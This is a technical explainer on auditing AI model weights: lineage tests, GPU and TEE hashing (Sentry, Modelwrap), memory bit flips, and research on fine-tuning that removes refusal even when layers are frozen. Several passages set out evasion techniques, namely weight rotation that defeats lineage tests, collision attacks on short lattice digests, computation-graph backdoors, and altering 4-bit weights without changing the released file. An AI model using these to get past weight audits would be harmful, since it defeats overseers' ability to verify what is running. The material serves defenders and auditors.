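Every descendant scored far above every unrelated model. Plain cosine similarity also separated the two groups perfectly when nobody had tried to disguise the models. But when Thakur and Khoury shuffled neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, cosine similarity fell by 0.93 to 0.99, while their own score changed by less than 0.0000001. An existing method called Re-Basin, which tries to undo the shuffling before comparing weights, was just as accurate in their tests. However, it took 388 milliseconds per pair of small GPT-2 models, compared with 5 milliseconds for their method.

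They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further, scored only 0.336. The other seven had the same architecture but separate origins. The paper's text gives their scores as below 0.00005 in absolute value, but its table gives 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA.

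### When the lineage test fails

Thakur and Khoury set the test's threshold at the highest score among models known to be unrelated to the original. With $n$ such models, the chance that another unrelated model scores above the threshold is at most $1/(n+1)$, if all of them are comparable. With the seven unrelated LLaMA-style models, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 12.5%. The wide gap between the scores suggests that the true rate is much lower, but guaranteeing 1% would require 99 independently trained models with the same architecture.

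Heavy changes to a descendant model can also hide its origin. In tests on small networks, removing 85% of the weights lowered the score to 0.58, while the highest score for an unrelated model was 0.20. A deliberate attack on such networks lowered the score to the threshold with only a 1.5% loss in performance, but pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

A more serious weakness is that someone can rotate the vectors that pass between blocks. Rotating them by a matrix $Q$ turns $M$ into $QMQ^T$, which has the same trace, but its remainder no longer resembles the original's. Thakur and Khoury argue that models such as LLaMA resist this because their normalization layers multiply each entry of a vector by a learned scale, so a rotation would change the model's outputs.

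The user can easily remove that obstacle by multiplying the learned scales into the next weight matrix and setting them all to 1. The normalization then only divides the vector by a number that depends on its length, which rotation doesn't change. The user can then fold the rotation into the other matrices, and the model gives the same outputs apart from rounding. A thief could probably use this to defeat the test without any loss in performance.

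The test also requires access to both sets of weights, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width. If someone has merged several models or copied only some blocks, the score falls roughly in line with the share inherited but doesn't show which blocks they took. Tensor digests can identify blocks copied exactly. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. A dated entry in a signing log can help by proving that one of the models existed by a certain time.

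## How are weights checked when a model is loaded and run?

Hashing a model's files shows which weights are on disk. To know which weights produce a service's answers, an auditor also needs to know that the server loaded those files, that nothing altered the weights during loading, and that they haven't changed since. Software can check the weights as it reads them from disk, or hash them again in the GPU's memory. When somebody else runs the server, users need evidence that the check took place, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide.

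### Between the disk and the processor

A server usually reads the weights from disk into ordinary memory and then copies them to the GPU. Suppose an operator hashes the file at 9:00 and the server loads it at 9:05. Anyone who replaces the file in those five minutes can make the server run different weights, even though the check passed. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. A program can close it by hashing the copy in memory that it sends to the GPU.

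The CPU can't hash the weights as they load if they never pass through ordinary memory. NVIDIA's GPUDirect can move data straight from storage to the GPU. The CPU would then have to read the file separately to hash it, and a compromised storage system could return different bytes for each read.

Loading can also cause false alarms. The server may convert the weights to another format, join several matrices into one, or split a matrix between GPUs, so that the contents of GPU memory no longer match the published tensor digests. An auditor who has the file can repeat the loading with the same software and settings, hash the result, and use that digest as the reference.

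Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, points out that users of an ordinary online service can't tell whether the provider has silently quantized the model. Even a provider that holds a correctly signed file could answer requests with a quantized version that is cheaper to run.

### Sentry

*Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi argue that a user should ideally check a model every time before using it, because insiders can tamper with stored copies. They cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Frequent checks are practical only if they are fast, so Sentry uses the parallel block hashing described earlier.

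PyTorch scatters a model's tensors around GPU memory, and Sentry can deal with this in three ways:

| Method | Procedure | Extra memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copy all the tensors into one continuous stretch of memory, then hash it | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Build a tree for each tensor, then combine the roots | 54 MB |
| In-place | Hash the blocks of all the tensors where they are, then build one tree | 54 MB |

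The methods differ in how they divide the weights into blocks or combine the digests, so they generally give different digests for the same model. The developer and the user therefore have to use the same method. The type of GPU doesn't matter, because hashing uses whole-number operations and involves no rounding. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types.

The per-layer method gives the separate digests that an auditor needs to check frozen layers after fine-tuning, but it is usually slower, particularly for models with many small tensors. ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters in 932 tensors, took longer to hash than VGG19, which has 143 million parameters in 38 tensors. The signed record also grows from 558 bytes for a single digest to 294 KB for ResNet152's full list, which is still tiny compared with the model.

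The speedup of 269 times mentioned earlier is the largest for Merkle trees, though lattice hashing, described below, reached 500 times. It applies to GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3, using the in-place method on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Speedups for SHA-256 on the same GPU were between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the baseline was already fast. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times with SHA-256.

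The comparison also varies both the hardware and the method. The CPU baseline hashed the model in one sequential pass, which can't be divided among processor cores, while the GPU built a tree. The test machine's CPU had 64 cores, so building a tree on the CPU would probably have narrowed the gap.

Sentry is meant to detect tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory, whether on the model hub, in transit, or on the user's own disk. It assumes that the computers doing the signing and checking are secure. Its threat model excludes changes made after the check and dishonest providers, who could skip the check and send customers the expected digest. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running Sentry in a GPU-based trusted execution environment (TEE) to relax the assumption about the user's computer.

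### Updating a lattice hash

Sentry can also combine block digests by adding them, a method called lattice hashing. It hashes each block together with its position, splits the resulting digest into 16-bit numbers, and adds the corresponding numbers from all the blocks. If a total exceeds 65,535, it keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536. When block $i$ changes from $M_i$ to $M_i'$, the new digest is

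$$S' = S - h(i \,\|\, M_i) + h(i \,\|\, M_i')$$

where $S$ is the old digest and $h$ is the hash function for one block.

Suppose a model has three blocks, and the first 16-bit numbers in their digests are 50,000, 30,000 and 10,000. They add up to 90,000, and subtracting 65,536 leaves 24,464. If training changes the second block's number to 5,000, the update gives 24,464 − 30,000 + 5,000 = −536. Adding 65,536 gives 65,000, the same result as adding 50,000, 5,000 and 10,000 from scratch.

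The update needs only the old and new digests of the changed block, while a Merkle tree over a million blocks would need about 20 new digests. But the updated digest would not reveal a change to any other block, so an auditor who wants to confirm that frozen layers stayed frozen still has to hash those layers again.

Addition also allows the blocks to arrive in any order. Sentry uses this to check training data, which software normally shuffles. It hashes each example when it reaches the GPU and adds the digest to a running total for the example's source. After a full pass through the data, each total should match the one that the source signed. This checks the data that the program actually loaded, which a hash of the weights can't do. But the comparison comes at the end of the pass, so the model may already have trained on a bad example.

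Sentry's lattice digests are 64 bytes long, which is too short to stop a capable attacker. The attacker could take a tampered model, prepare many variants of some of its blocks by changing the last bits of a few weights, and look for one variant of each block such that the digests add up to the signed total. A known method for such searches, Wagner's generalized birthday attack, needs roughly

$$k \cdot 2^{512/(1+\log_2 k)}$$

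operations when the attacker can vary $k$ blocks. With 65,536 blocks, or about 540 MB of weights, this is about $2^{46}$, which is within reach of a well-equipped attacker. Lattice hashes designed for security use much longer digests, typically 2,048 bytes. Sentry's Merkle tree with SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness and is the better choice for an audit.

### Checking every block as it is read

Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, checks the weights during loading. It relies on dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. The model is stored on a read-only disk image with a Merkle tree of its blocks. Whenever a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and uses the tree to check it against a root hash received at startup. If the hashes don't match, the program gets an error instead of the data. The software that serves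 the model needs no changes.

Tinfoil gives the example of a 140 GB model split into 4 KB blocks, which makes about 34.2 million blocks (140 billion bytes divided by 4,096). A binary tree with 25 levels has room for $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million blocks, so this model would need 26 levels.

Modelwrap's actual tree is much shallower. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so a 4 KB block can hold 128 of them, and each block of digests has up to 128 blocks beneath it instead of two:

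| Level | 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|
| Model | 34,179,688 |
| Digests of the model's blocks | 267,029 |
| Next level | 2,087 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top | 1 |

The root is the digest of the top block. To check one block of the model from scratch, the kernel hashes that block and one from each of the four levels above it. It can keep track of which blocks of digests it has already checked, so it doesn't have to repeat the full path for each of the model's 34 million blocks. Together, the digests take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the model's size, which is consistent with the overhead Tinfoil reports.

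In Tinfoil's own tests on fast solid-state drives, the checks made loading take about 80% longer when every block came from the disk. The company expects an improvement in Linux 6.19 to speed up such reads by about 35%. Preparing an image takes longer (13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB model Kimi K2), but the company does this only once for each version. Dm-verity does no further work once the weights are in GPU memory, so it does not slow the model's answers, but it also cannot detect later changes to the weights.

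### Tying the root to a running service

A user of a remote service can't see which root the server's kernel received. The evidence comes from attestation, in which a TEE measures the software that it starts and signs a report of the measurement. By itself, this wouldn't cover the weights, because the server loads them after the report's measurements are complete. Modelwrap solves the problem as follows:

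1. Tinfoil downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums, and packages them in a way that others can reproduce exactly.
2. It computes the Merkle root of the image.
3. It puts the root in the kernel's startup command.
4. The TEE measures the kernel and its startup command, and signs the result.
5. The kernel checks every block that the server reads from the image against the root.
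6. The user's software checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

The report therefore covers the root and the code that enforces it, and the root covers the weights. If the computer's owner swaps the disk after startup, the server gets errors when it tries to read the new blocks. A signature checked only once, after downloading, would not catch the swap.

Anyone can repeat the packaging of a public model and compare roots, but users of a private model can confirm only that the root is the same as last time. The root also covers configuration files, so it can change even when the weights don't. An auditor interested in certain tensors can compute their digests once from the image, then use the root to confirm that the service still loads that image.

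Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the measured software, which the root doesn't cover. The manufacturer's keys authenticate the report, and its chip has to resist physical attacks. The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A program could load the approved weights and then quantize them, add an adapter, or fetch other weights over the network, so someone has to read the code to rule this out. The report must also be linked to the user's encrypted connection. Otherwise, a provider could show the report from one machine and answer from another.

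A TEE that covers only the CPU can't protect the weights once they are sent to an ordinary GPU, so the GPU needs protection too. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support isolated computing. Intel has designed TDX Connect to extend its TEE for virtual machines to devices such as GPUs. A user should check that the attestation covers the GPU as well as the CPU.

### Memory faults after a successful check

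GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. A stray particle, a worn-out cell or electrical interference can change the charge and flip the bit. The wrong value then stays in the weights until the server reloads them. The file on disk is still correct, and so is the attestation report, because it describes how the system started.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In a bf16 weight of 0.02, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the value by less than 1%. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent multiplies the value by $2^{128}$, to about $7 \times 10^{36}$, which can overwhelm everything else in the layer's calculation.

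Attackers can also cause bit flips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory in a way that disturbs nearby cells, including those holding another program's data. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU and reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*, a single flipped bit lowered accuracy from 80% to 1%.

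The main defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits computed from the data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in NVIDIA's workstation GPUs, which appears to add one byte for every 16 bytes of data, or 6.25%. It can correct one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

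Three random faults in the same 16 bytes should be very rare, but Lin and colleagues deliberately induced double and triple flips, including on a GPU with error correction switched on. A security notice from OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, repeats NVIDIA's advice to keep error correction on but not rely on it alone. The notice also recommends monitoring counts of corrected and uncorrected errors. This takes little effort and can give an early warning, but the counts can miss the silent errors that most need detecting.

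### Rechecking weights in memory

An operator can detect silent errors by rehashing the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals. The reference digest should come from GPU memory immediately after a verified load, so that harmless format changes during loading don't cause false alarms. If a later digest differs, a Merkle tree identifies the damaged block, and the server can reload it from disk.

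A recheck catches any change still present when it hashes the block. It misses weights that someone altered and restored between checks, and errors in the calculations themselves. It also detects changes only after they happen, so a service that answers 1,000 requests a minute and rechecks its weights every ten minutes may give up to 10,000 answers from damaged weights before a recheck detects the damage.

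*Sentry*'s tests give a rough idea of how much time repeated checks would take on a busy server, although they measured only single checks. If the 269-fold speedup applies to the 26-second hash of GPT2-XL, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds. At the same rate, a 140 GB model would need roughly 2 seconds of GPU time per check, which is about 3% of one GPU's time if checks run every minute and 0.3% if they run every ten minutes. A model this large would be spread over several GPUs, which could each hash their own part. Sequential hashing on a CPU would take at least seven minutes per check, plus the time to copy the weights out of the GPU.

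The operator can avoid a long pause by checking a few blocks at a time in rotation. If 1% of the blocks are checked every six seconds, each block is checked every ten minutes. Choosing the 1% at random would be worse for finding a single damaged block, because the selection could miss that block many rounds in a row.

Rechecking the weights doesn't protect users from a dishonest operator if the operator runs the check. Even if an auditor sends a fresh random string for the server to hash along with the weights, the operator could compute the reply from a correct copy of the model while serving a different one. The rechecking program therefore has to run inside the TEE, as part of the measured software, and read the same memory that the model uses.

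Memory faults can also affect an audit of training. If a bit flips in a frozen tensor and the program saves the damaged value in the next checkpoint, the tensor's digest changes even though the developer kept the promise to freeze it. An auditor who compares the two checkpoints will find that only one bit of the tensor differs. Ordinary training would rarely change just one bit, but a deliberate edit to one weight could.

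## If the protected weights are unchanged, can the model behave differently?

Yes. A model's output $y$ depends on its protected parameters $P$, its other parameters $R$ and the input $x$:

$$y = f(P, R, x)$$

A matching digest shows that $P$ is the same after training as before, but training can still change $R$. The output for a given input is certain to stay the same only if $R$ is also unchanged or the change in $R$ does not affect that output.

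### Two small examples

Take a network with two layers,

$$y = W_2\, g(W_1 x)$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $W_1$ is the 2×2 identity matrix, $W_2 = (3, 1)$ and $x = (1, 2)$. The first layer gives $(1, 2)$ and the second gives $3 + 2 = 5$. If training changes $W_2$ to $(-3, -1)$, the output becomes −5, and the output for every other input changes sign too. $W_1$ has exactly the same bytes as before, so its digest matches.

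Protecting $W_2$ instead wouldn't keep the output the same either. Doubling $W_1$ doubles the numbers that reach the second layer, so the original $W_2$ now gives 10. A frozen layer's output can change when earlier layers change.

The second example uses an adapter. Let the base matrix be the identity, and let the adapter add a matrix of rank 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

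The input $(3, 5)$ used to give $(3, 5)$ and now gives $(-3, 5)$. The base matrix's digest is unchanged because the −2 is in the adapter. If the sign of the first coordinate decided whether a model refused a request, this adapter would turn every refusal into an answer.

### When the output must stay the same

The model's output is guaranteed to stay the same if the input, the program, and every parameter and buffer used in the computation are unchanged, and execution is deterministic. Buffers include the running statistics of batch normalization. Many programs that run language models pick each word partly at random, so deterministic execution also requires them to make the same choices each time.

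Freezing every layer from the input up to some point gives a weaker guarantee. Those layers still compute the same numbers for the same text, but each word a language model generates becomes part of its input. Once the upper layers produce a different word, the frozen layers receive a different input.

Removing an adapter from a frozen base model restores the full guarantee that unchanged weights give unchanged behavior. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, writes the output as $f(x; \theta, \phi)$, where $\theta$ is the frozen base and $\phi$ is the adapter. Unloading $\phi$ leaves the original function of $\theta$ and $x$. If the precision and the evaluation procedure are also the same, the output probabilities are identical and their KL divergence from the original is zero, because the same calculation on the same numbers gives the same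 result. This is useful to an auditor, who can check the main condition, that $\theta$ is unchanged, by hashing it.

Konduru measures recovery with

$$\mathrm{RF} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{rec}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_0 \,\|\, f_{\text{adapt}})}$$

where $f_0$ is the original model, $f_{\text{adapt}}$ the adapted one and $f_{\text{rec}}$ the model after the attempted reset. A value of 1 means complete recovery. In Konduru's experiments, unloading an adapter restored the original behaviour to within numerical precision, but models whose shared weights had changed still differed after the reset.

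Konduru argues that changes to shared weights generally can't be reversed without a saved copy of the originals. With an unmerged adapter, the frozen base is that copy.

### Freezing the weights behind refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even if the new data are harmless. Several groups have tried to find the parts of a model responsible for refusal and freeze them.

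*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) gives an early negative result. Removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama2-7B-chat, chosen for their importance to safety but not to other tasks, made the model comply with almost every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5, down from 0.58. To test whether freezing a small set of weights would protect refusal, the researchers froze increasing shares of the most safety-relevant weights and fine-tuned the rest on examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. They then measured how often the model failed to refuse 100 harmful requests.

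| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing weights helped after ten examples but made little difference after 50, even when two-thirds of them were frozen. Removing weights tests whether the original model depends on them to refuse, not whether the other weights can be trained to bypass them.

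Freezing whole layers looked more promising. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) identified a group of middle layers in each of four models, such as layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning helped preserve refusal, but freezing earlier or later layers did not.

The strongest positive result comes from freezing the lowest layers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After retraining on half of the old questions, the model could answer nearly all of the other half, so the new training had left the facts in the model and mainly damaged its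 ability to use them. Freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods reached 22%.

Freezing layers also worked in a small safety test. Fine-tuning LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests to 99.80%. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.61%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.15%. The reduction was very large, but ten examples is also the amount of data at which freezing helped in the 2024 experiment.

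### A larger attack on frozen models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested layer freezing against more harmful data. They first fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which almost eliminated refusal. To find where they could restore it, they replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original model's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned when they did this at around layer 15 to 17.

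They then started again from the original models, froze every layer up to the point identified this way, and repeated the attack on the layers above. The table gives the ranges over three runs. Llama-Guard, a model trained to classify responses, labeled answers as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before | Refusal after, with freezing | Unsafe answers, no freezing | Unsafe answers, with freezing |
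|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 |

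The frozen layers were bit-identical to the originals, so their digests would have matched, yet the models almost never refused. Freezing did make the answers less harmful. More of them were rated safe without a standard refusal, and two-thirds of these included an explicit legal or ethical warning.

Lee and colleagues also froze the layers that *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* had identified in its four models, then trained the models on openly harmful examples. Refusal fell from above 0.92 to between 0.00 and 0.19, no better than when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. The earlier tests had used ordinary instructions or data containing a hidden trigger.

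Further measurements on Llama showed that the attack had worked through a different mechanism. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, restoring the original activations brought refusal back only when done at layer 27 or 28. Before the attack, the upper layers had relied on information from the frozen layers to produce refusals. The frozen layers still passed on that information after the attack, but the upper layers had learned to respond to it differently, much as $W_2$ did in the two-layer example.

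*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a defence that relies on the same flexibility. The method freezes the neurons most important for safety and gradually prunes them, so that further training forms new safety neurons in other parts of the model. This is meant to stop an attacker from disabling refusal by removing a few neurons.

Freezing still helps when a little harmful data gets into training by accident. In Llama, it preserved refusal after ten harmful examples but not after 25. When five of 100 training examples were harmful, the model learned its new task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8–14%.

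Freezing nearly all layers protects more, but not reliably. With only the last one or two layers trainable, the two OLMo models kept refusal rates of 0.33 to 0.96, while rates for the other four models fell to 0.13 or below. Freezing this much also limits legitimate training, a drawback of freezing that *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

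Refusal might depend on a linear subspace that doesn't correspond to particular layers or weights. If that subspace were separate from the directions needed for other tasks, a developer could protect it while training the rest of the model freely.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used SVD to find the main directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics problems, harmful examples, or a mixture, and kept or removed the part of the update that lay in those directions.

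Keeping these directions made useful updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful than keeping the same number of random directions. When 20% of the training data was harmful, removing the directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. In the models with standard safety training, harmful updates overlapped more with useful updates than with the original safety update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace of the weights isolates safety, and that defences based on removing such a subspace will usually also reduce performance.

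Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had more success with directions that they recalculated throughout training. They found that gradients for safe responses were concentrated in relatively few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten largest singular values of these gradients accounted for 85% of the sum of all the squared singular values, compared with 45% for mathematics gradients and 35% for code gradients.

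The method computes two gradients at each step, one from the user's data and one from a single example of a refusal. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the user's gradient that lies in the main safety directions. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after training on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the method |
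|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.955 | 0.019 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.985 | 0.240 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.121 | 0.988 | 0.124 |

In a separate test on mathematics data, Llama scored 0.847 with the method and 0.849 without it. These results count against the broader claim that projecting updates away from safety directions must reduce performance by a similar amount. The results are possible even if safety has no permanent subspace of its own, because the directions can change at every step. An auditor therefore can't check this method by hashing one fixed projection of the weights before and after training, and would have to replay the steps instead.

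In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) collect a layer's inputs while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, apply SVD, and rewrite the weight matrix in terms of the resulting fixed directions. They then freeze the coefficients that most affect the loss on refusals.

In one test on Llama-2-7B, four types of attack succeeded at an average rate of 53.84% after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced the rate to 33.95%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.43%. Freezing 10% of the coefficients in the new directions reduced it to 14.67%. The difference between the two methods was smaller in a direct comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the rate was 9.17% with selected original weights frozen and 6.90% with selected coefficients frozen. Accuracy on mathematics problems was slightly lower with the coefficients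 frozen, at 38.99% compared with 40.41%.

To check this method, an auditor would need a projection hash of the frozen coefficients rather than a tensor hash. The tests used ordinary tasks as training data, so the results show protection against accidental damage but not against a determined attack.

Lee and colleagues show that an attacker's choices can affect whether a few directions of the weight update contain most of the damage. After short attacks that changed only the attention layers, removing the update's two largest singular directions restored refusal to between 0.76 and 1.00 in four models. When Llama was trained for eight epochs instead of three, this repair restored refusal to only about a third of the original rate. When the attacker deliberately spread the update over more directions, the repair restored no refusal.

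### What small drift implies about outputs

A developer might allow the unprotected weights to change, but only slightly. To turn a limit on drift into a limit on behaviour, an auditor needs to know how sensitive the output is to the weights. If $D$ is the change in the weights, a typical bound is

$$\|f(W + D, x) - f(W, x)\| \le K \|D\|$$

The constant $K$ must hold for the input in question and for all the weights between the old and new values. A proof that the drift is small doesn't provide $K$. Shang and colleagues also say that complying with their limits doesn't guarantee benign behaviour.

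In the two-layer network, a change $D$ to $W_1$ can change the output by at most $\|W_2\|\,\|D\|\,\|x\|$, where $\|W_2\|$ is the largest factor by which $W_2$ can lengthen a vector. Suppose $W_1$ is the identity, $x = (1, 1)$, and $W_2$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the first diagonal entry of $W_1$ changes the output by 1, while adding 0.1 to the second changes it by only 0.01. The bound is about 1.41 in both cases because $\|W_2\|$ depends only on the direction that $W_2$ stretches most, so it is reasonably close for the first change but 141 times too large for the second.

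Depth makes such bounds much looser. If each of 32 layers can lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 1.5, the 31 layers above the first could magnify a change by a factor of about 290,000. A drift of 0.001 in the first layer would then give a bound of about 290 for an input of length 1. The true change is usually far smaller, because a change reaches the bound only if it lines up with the most sensitive direction in every layer.

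Zheng and colleagues use output bounds to help explain why freezing the bottom layers reduces forgetting. Their analysis replaces the language model with a stack of linear layers, each of which adds its result to its input. It assumes that the weights and the changes to them are small, and that the changes are at right angles to the existing weights. For a stack like this, limiting each weight matrix's norm to $a$ and each change's norm to $b$ gives a simple bound on the output shift for $n$ layers and an input of length 1:

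$$(1 + a + b)^n - (1 + a)^n$$

With 32 layers, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, the bound is about 7.1. Freezing six layers reduces it only modestly, to about 5.6, no matter which six are frozen. The bound therefore can't explain why freezing the bottom six layers of LLaMa-2-7B-Chat reduced harmful compliance from 99.80% to 1.15%.

Even if an auditor can tightly bound how much a model's scores change, the model may choose different words. Suppose the score for beginning an answer with "Sorry" is 2.01 and the score for "Sure" is 2.00. Lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 reverses their order. To guarantee the same choice, the auditor needs a bound smaller than half the gap between the top two scores. The bound must meet this condition for every later word too, and a single different word changes the input for the rest of the answer.

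Zhang and colleagues instead bound the change in the loss on safe responses, $\mathcal{L}_s$, at each step of their method:

$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_{t+1}) - \mathcal{L}_s(\theta_t) \le \frac{K_s \eta^2}{2} \|g_t\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_t$ is the user's gradient with the safety directions removed, and $K_s$ limits how quickly the slope of the safety loss can change. The bound is proportional to $\eta^2$, but it leaves out the effect of moving along any part of the safety gradient that the method failed to remove. That effect is proportional to $\eta$, so it can dominate at small learning rates. The ten main directions in Llama account for 85% of the squared singular values, so the omitted part may not be negligible. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used AdamW.

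## If the whole weight file is unchanged, can the model behave differently?

The model can behave differently because a server needs more than the weight file to produce an answer. The previous section treated the function $f$ in $y = f(P, R, x)$ as fixed. A digest of the whole file covers $P$ and $R$, but not the calculation $f$ or the input $x$. To produce $x$, the server splits the user's text into tokens, adds instructions, and may include stored context. It can also load extra parameters from other files.

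### What surrounds the weights

A model's computation graph lists its operations and the order in which they run. In the two-layer network $y = W_2\, g(W_1 x)$, adding a final multiplication by −1 would reverse the sign of every output without changing either matrix. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed that altering a language model's graph can change its behaviour while checks of its weights still pass. They recommend hashing the full graph as well as the weights.

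Graphs also change for innocent reasons, since conversion tools often rewrite them to run faster. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of more than 500 models in which the accuracy of nearly 30% of the classification networks changed after such a rewrite.

The tokenizer converts text to token numbers and back. If someone swaps the entries for "yes" and "no" in its vocabulary, a model that computes the same scores as before will print the opposite answer. Less obvious settings also matter, such as where the tokenizer adds padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. *In-Cell Learning* describes a published version of Qwen3-1.7B whose tokenizer padded on the left instead of the right, so further training also taught the model to predict each text's first word from the padding. The trained model answered 88.8% of questions about new facts correctly, compared with 95.7%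 for the researchers' own copy. With padding on the right, the published version averaged 94.3%.

A prompt template surrounds the user's message with markers that show who is speaking, and it often includes standing instructions. An operator who adds "Answer in French" to the template changes every reply without modifying the weights.

The configuration includes settings such as how randomly the server picks words and how long an answer may be. In one test from *In-Cell Learning*, a model trained on 99 lottery draws seemed to have learned none of them because the program stopped each answer after 16 tokens, which cut off the end of the last number. With a higher limit, the same model got all 99 right.

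Added parameters can take forms other than the adapters discussed earlier. A method called GRACE keeps corrections in a separate table, which the server checks as it processes each prompt. When researchers added an entry for each of 507 test questions, the model's score rose from 2.0% to 91.1% without any change to its original weights.

### A 4-bit file that stays the same while the weights move

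The main example in *In-Cell Learning* concerns the weights themselves. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and the server restores the weight by multiplying its code's value by the block's scale. Each code represents an interval of original values that all round to it. A server can move a weight within its interval, and rounding it again under the same scale will still give the code in the released file.

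Take the block from the earlier example, where the scale is 1.00 and any weight above 0.8615 gets the top code, 15:

| Weight used by the server | Code under the released scale | Value restored from that code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 0.87 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 0.86 | 14 | 0.723 |

Lowering the weight from 1.00 to 0.87 reduces its contribution to the layer's output by 13% without changing the code. Lowering it to 0.86 would change the code.

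The training method, CellFill, keeps each weight inside its interval with the formula

$$w = \hat{w} + M \tanh(z)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the released value, $M$ is the farthest the weight can safely move, and $z$ is a number that training can change. Because $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't move by more than $M$. In the example, the method leaves a margin of 1% of the interval's width at each edge, which makes $M$ about 0.136. If $\tanh(z)$ is −0.958, the weight becomes 0.87. The values of $z$ for a whole matrix come from the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA.

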